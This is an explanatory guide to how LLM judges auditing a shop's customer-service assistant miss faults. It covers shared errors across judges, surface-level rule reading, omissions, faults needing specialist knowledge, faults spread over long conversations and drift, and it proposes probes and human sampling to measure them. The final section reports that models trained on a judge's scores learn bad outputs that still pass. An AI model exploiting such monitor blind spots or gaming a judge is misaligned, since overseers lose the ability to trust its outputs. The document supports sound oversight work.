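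Panels of cheaper models may be especially poor at finding rare bad texts among long, free-form outputs. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied this task in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*. Models did better than crowdworkers overall, but the task was difficult for both. Panels of cheaper models matched the developers' own judgements less well than panels of frontier models did, unlike in earlier work on short factual questions.

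### Errors that different models share

The shop could add a second judge and read every reply that either one flags. A fault then goes unnoticed only if both judges miss it. If each judge misses 20% of faults and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they miss exactly the same faults, the second judge adds nothing and together they still miss 20%.

Most pairs of judges fall somewhere in between. If each judge misses a share m of the faults and φ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

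m² + φ × m × (1 − m)

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling e-commerce data, measured an average error correlation of 0.34 between judges from different families and 0.53 between judges from the same family. Those figures cover all errors, including false alarms, but they give an idea of the cost:

| Correlation between misses | Faults missed by both | Out of 200 faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% | 8 |
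| 0.34 (different families) | 9.4% | 19 |
| 0.53 (same family) | 12.5% | 25 |
| 1 (identical) | 20% | 40 |

One likely reason for the overlap is that models from different companies learn from similar data by similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

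Kim and colleagues also used some models' answers as the key for grading other models. These judges overrated weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it has made the same mistake. They underrated stronger models, because they sometimes marked a right answer as wrong when their own answer was wrong. The shop's judge is weaker than its assistant, so it could both flag good replies and pass errors that it shares with the assistant.

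*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. It measures similarity with a statistic like Cohen's kappa, but defines expected agreement as the agreement two models of the same accuracy would reach if they made their mistakes independently.

Nine open judges marked written answers from 39 models to difficult questions, without an answer key. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as right and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to it, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. Across 130 models, more capable models also made more similar mistakes. The data come from multiple-choice tests and older open models, so they don't show how much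 the mistakes of today's frontier models overlap.

Larger panels help less than their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine judges from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, which is close to checking a reply against a policy. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. With k judges, the number of independent votes that would carry as much information is

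k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce less than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. On two further datasets, the best single judge beat the whole panel. Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings, because the answer counted as right was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed.

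The company behind each judge is only a rough guide to which judges will err together. In SynthAVE, errors overlapped less between judges from different families, and Apollo Research's study found the same for some families. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and it reports that the shared errors are not explained by family, prompt style or training seed. Two judges that differed only in training seed had an error correlation of 0.36–0.39, only moderately above the average of 0.24 between different models.

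The shop can measure the overlap by counting the faulty probes that both judges miss. These probes should include mistakes the assistant actually made, labelled by people, because planted faults can hide shared blind spots, and so can labels from other models.

In Kohli's tests, more sophisticated ways of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. A different kind of check may help more, such as a short program that extracts the number of days from a reply and compares it with a table of return periods. The program will have its own faults, but they are unlikely to be the same as the judges'.

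### Reacting to the wording instead of the rule

One judge might flag a promise of 60-day returns because it contradicts the shop's policy, and another because it sounds too generous. Both judges would get this case right, but if the shop extended its return period to 60 days, only the first would stop flagging the promise.

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, built a test that separates the two. Each item combines two rules with two situations. In one, a bank may use simplified checks on dormant accounts up to a limit that depends on the type of account. Both accounts hold $2,500:

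| Rule | Retail account | Institutional account |
|---|---|---|
| Retail limit $1,000, institutional limit $5,000 | Violation | Allowed |
| Retail limit $5,000, institutional limit $1,000 | Allowed | Violation |

Each rule and each situation appears once with each outcome, so a detector can't succeed by reading only the rule or only the situation. It has to find the limit for the right type of account and compare it with the balance. Sadhu and colleagues wrote 200 such sets in eight fields of regulation.

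Fast detectors, including activation probes and the "guard" models that companies use to screen text for violations, scored close to chance. Some guards never receive the rule, so they could not have passed. The failure of Latent Policy Guard is more informative because this 4-billion-parameter model is designed to read a custom policy, yet its AUROC was 0.535. It named the right clause 91–95% of the time, which would give an auditor reason to trust its verdicts, but when the researchers replaced that clause with its permissive counterpart, only 7.1% of its "unsafe" verdicts changed.

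The result depends heavily on how the judge is used. Llama 3.1 8B, acting as an ordinary judge, had an AUROC of 0.507 when it had to answer with a single token and 0.849 when it could reason step by step first. With reasoning, it got all four cells right in about three quarters of the sets. The second test used only 40 sets and far more computing power, so it doesn't prove that reasoning is always necessary or sufficient. But the shop can't safely assume that every judge ignores the rule, or that its own judge applies it.

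Ordinary probes can hide this fault completely. On a large collection of compliance cases, Sadhu and colleagues found that a simple measure of positive or negative tone, fitted on film reviews, separated violations from permitted conduct with an average AUROC of 0.914. It worked without the rules because the violations sounded negative. In four of the seven public compliance benchmarks they checked, a model that counts words and never sees the policy could largely separate violations from permitted conduct.

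The shop can make better probes by changing the policy and leaving the reply alone. If boots have 30 days and coats have 60, a promise of 60 days for boots is wrong. Swapping the two periods in the judge's prompt makes the same promise right, so the judge should stop flagging it. If the flag remains, the shop can let the judge reason before its verdict, or require it to state the applicable and promised periods before comparing them.

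Larger judges may rely on surface features too. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) collected 105,600 evaluations by three frontier judges. They concluded that the judges wrote sophisticated critiques but based their scores on shared surface features. The judges ranked the 32 generators almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but the correlation for individual outputs was only 0.72. Their scores were least consistent for the best outputs. Rubrics based on subject knowledge made the judges' assessments more meaningful, but only in some fields.

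### Things the output leaves out

An assistant tells a customer that she can return her boots within 30 days but doesn't mention that they must be unworn. Every statement in the reply is true, so a judge that compares each sentence with the policy finds nothing to flag.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measured this with notes of medical consultations. Hospitals and clinics increasingly use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, and published audits have found that omissions are its most common error. The researchers made 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean note and a copy containing one fault. They removed a fact from the copy in 298 pairs and added or altered one in the rest. They then counted how often a judge that had read the transcript gave the faulty note the lower score.

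Eight judge designs told the flawed note from the perfect one in 79–94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50–63% when a fact had been omitted. Guessing would give 50%. When the judges saw one note at a time, as they would in practice, none flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than perfect ones. Rewording the prompt, voting and automatic prompt optimisation mostly made the judges stricter or more lenient towards all notes. Human reviewers may not have the same weakness. In a separate study cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other errors.

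Their explanation is that the question "Is anything missing?" gives the model no text to examine. The remedy is to turn it into questions that do. The system first lists the facts established in the transcript, then checks for each one whether the note contains it. Having the list accounted for about a third of the improvement, and the separate verdict on each fact for the rest. These are the results for two versions:

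| Method | Notes with omissions flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Separate check for each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| The same procedure in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt costs about a tenth as much when each consultation has one note. Both methods still miss most omissions, and both fail when the note repeats the removed fact in full elsewhere, usually under another heading. If 200 of the shop's 10,000 replies left out a condition, the single prompt would catch about 74 of them and raise about 600 false alarms.

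Someone also has to decide which omissions matter, since a good summary leaves things out on purpose. Two frontier models agreed on the seriousness of missing facts barely more often than chance, with a kappa of 0.18. With a written rubric, a different pair of models reached 0.66. In *OmitEHR*, Lin and Welch (2026) instead trained a detector on clinicians' past summaries so that it could learn which facts they usually included. Across 25 hospital admissions, the detector found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that clinicians confirmed as meaningful, compared with 3.3 for a pipeline built on a language model. The review counted only omissions that each method found, so we don't know how many both missed.

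Auditors can make omission probes by deleting facts, but this is harder than changing a date. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact, 44% of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact was still present somewhere or the note no longer read naturally. The supposedly sound probes need checking too, since all 98 clinician-written reference notes the team examined differed from the transcript in at least one important way. For the shop, the list of facts can be short, because a few conditions apply to every return, and the judge can check each reply for them one by one.

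### Faults that need specialist knowledge

If a customer asks an assistant whether a pair of work boots is suitable for handling a particular chemical, the judge may have no more relevant knowledge than the assistant. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT-based judge may give high marks to GPT-written text because both models lack the same knowledge.

In *FindTheFlaws*, the most direct measurement, judges caught between 24% and 79% of GPT-4's wrong answers to medical exam questions. Evidence from law is mixed. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), three models took the qualifying exam for the Polish body that hears appeals about public contracts. The examining committee gave GPT-4.1's written judgment 37 points out of 100, Claude 4 Sonnet's 30 and a smaller Polish model's 8. Another language model's marks differed substantially from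 the committee's. The committee said the best texts looked so much like real judicial documents that a non-expert might think a professional had drafted them.

*BriefMe* (2025) reports the opposite for a narrower task, completing an argument in an American legal brief. A qualified reviewer rated the judge's assessments at 4.9 and those of human experts between 3.1 and 4.3. But the study was small, the reviewer co-wrote the paper, and rating an argument's effectiveness is a different task from noticing that it misstates the law.

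The shop's staff can't make these probes. If they don't know that a claim about the boots is false, they will label the reply as sound, and a judge that passes it will appear to be right. The shop would have to pay someone with the relevant knowledge, perhaps from the manufacturer, to label a few dozen replies. It could also give the judge the manufacturer's data sheet, so that part of the problem becomes comparing two texts. If the judge still does badly, a specialist should answer those questions.

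### Faults spread over a long record

Suppose a customer wants to return a pair of boots and mentions in her second message that they were a Christmas present, which gives her 60 days to return them. Twenty messages later, the assistant tells her she has 30. Neither message is wrong by itself, so a judge that reads one reply at a time can't find the fault. Even a judge that reads the whole conversation has to connect two distant sentences to find it.

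The evidence for this blind spot is mostly indirect. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, showing the judge a long source document hardly improved its verdicts on summaries. Apollo Research had judges read complete coding sessions, but measured their severity scores, not how many faults they found. Neither study varied the distance between the two halves of a fault while keeping everything else the same.

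Software limits can make a judge miss more faults. Latent Policy Guard reads at most 1,024 tokens, so a long policy cuts off part of the conversation. On one benchmark, Sadhu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.91 without any policy and 0.68 with the correct one. Losing part of the conversation probably did so much harm because that benchmark was easy to solve from the conversation alone. Splitting a record into pieces causes a similar problem. If the shop cuts conversations into four equal parts and the two halves of a fault fall at random, they will land in different parts 75% of the time.

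To test for this, the shop can insert ordinary messages between the two halves of a contradiction, so that the same fault appears in conversations of 5, 20 and 80 messages. If sensitivity falls as the conversation grows, the shop could keep a running list of what the customer has said and what the assistant has promised, and check each new reply against it. This resembles Fox and colleagues' remedy for omissions. The list can leave out a detail that later matters, so it needs its own probes.

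### Faults outside the probe set

A probe set contains only the faults that someone thought of or had already found. Suppose the shop's probes cover wrong dates and prices, which make up 70% of its live faults, and the judge catches 90% of those. The other 30% are of kinds that nobody has tested, and the judge catches 10% of them. Its real sensitivity is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%

The shop would report 90%. Adding more wrong dates would make that figure more precise without bringing it any closer to 66%.

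People can find faults that the judge misses by reading a random sample of the replies it didn't flag. If an unknown type of fault affects 0.5% of unflagged replies and staff read 300 of them a month, each month's sample has a 78% chance (1 − 0.995³⁰⁰) of containing at least one reply with that fault. For a fault that affects 0.1%, the chance is 26% in any month and 97% over a year, by which time roughly a hundred customers would have received such a reply.

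The readers should have the policy and a list of conditions to check, or they may overlook the same omissions as the judge. They shouldn't see the judge's reasons for passing a reply, because those reasons could persuade them. When they find a new type of fault, the shop can make more examples of it, add them to the probes and measure how often the judge misses it. The shop can also find new types in customer complaints, but it shouldn't use complaints to estimate how common each type is.

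### Changes after the test

Even a complete probe set goes out of date. A new version of the assistant may stop confusing dates and start inventing exceptions, and the judge's sensitivity will have been measured on mistakes the assistant no longer makes. Jain and colleagues' regression assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every generator, which they call a strong assumption. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring the error rates again for every pair of generator and judge. Zhou and colleagues' tests of weak and strong generators show how much the error rates can change.

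Thresholds can also fail on new data. When Fox and colleagues moved from their own test notes to notes from three commercial products, none of their thresholds worked anymore. Their single-prompt method still outperformed the ordinary judges, but only after they recalibrated it on the new notes.

The shop should therefore repeat its tests after every change it makes, and at regular intervals in case a provider changes a model without notice. Fine-tuned judges need particular attention because they can fall behind newer generators. It helps to keep some old probes unchanged. If the judge's results on them get worse, the judge or its prompt has changed. If those results hold steady but staff find more faults among the unflagged replies, the assistant or the customers' questions have probably changed, and the shop needs new probes.

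The flag rate is a poor way to detect that the judge is missing more faults. If the new assistant makes twice as many faults and the judge catches half the share it used to, the number of correct flags stays the same. The monthly sample of unflagged replies would show the change, because it doesn't rely on the judge to find faults.

### Outputs trained to pass the judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that a model trained on a judge's scores can learn to produce bad outputs that score well, even with other judges.

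The shop should therefore not use the auditing judge to train the assistant. Training rewards whatever the judge passes, including the faults it misses, so those faults can become more common while the flag rate falls. The shop's dashboard would show an improvement as the judge's verdicts became less reliable. The shop's old probes might not reveal the problem, because they contain faults from before the training.

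Choosing between versions of the assistant's prompt by their flag rates creates a weaker form of the same pressure. If the shop wants a model's scores for training or for choosing prompts, it should use a different judge and keep the auditing judge's verdicts away from the people and programs that tune the assistant. People should still read a random sample of the outputs that the auditing judge passes, because a trained model's outputs can also mislead judges not used in its training.
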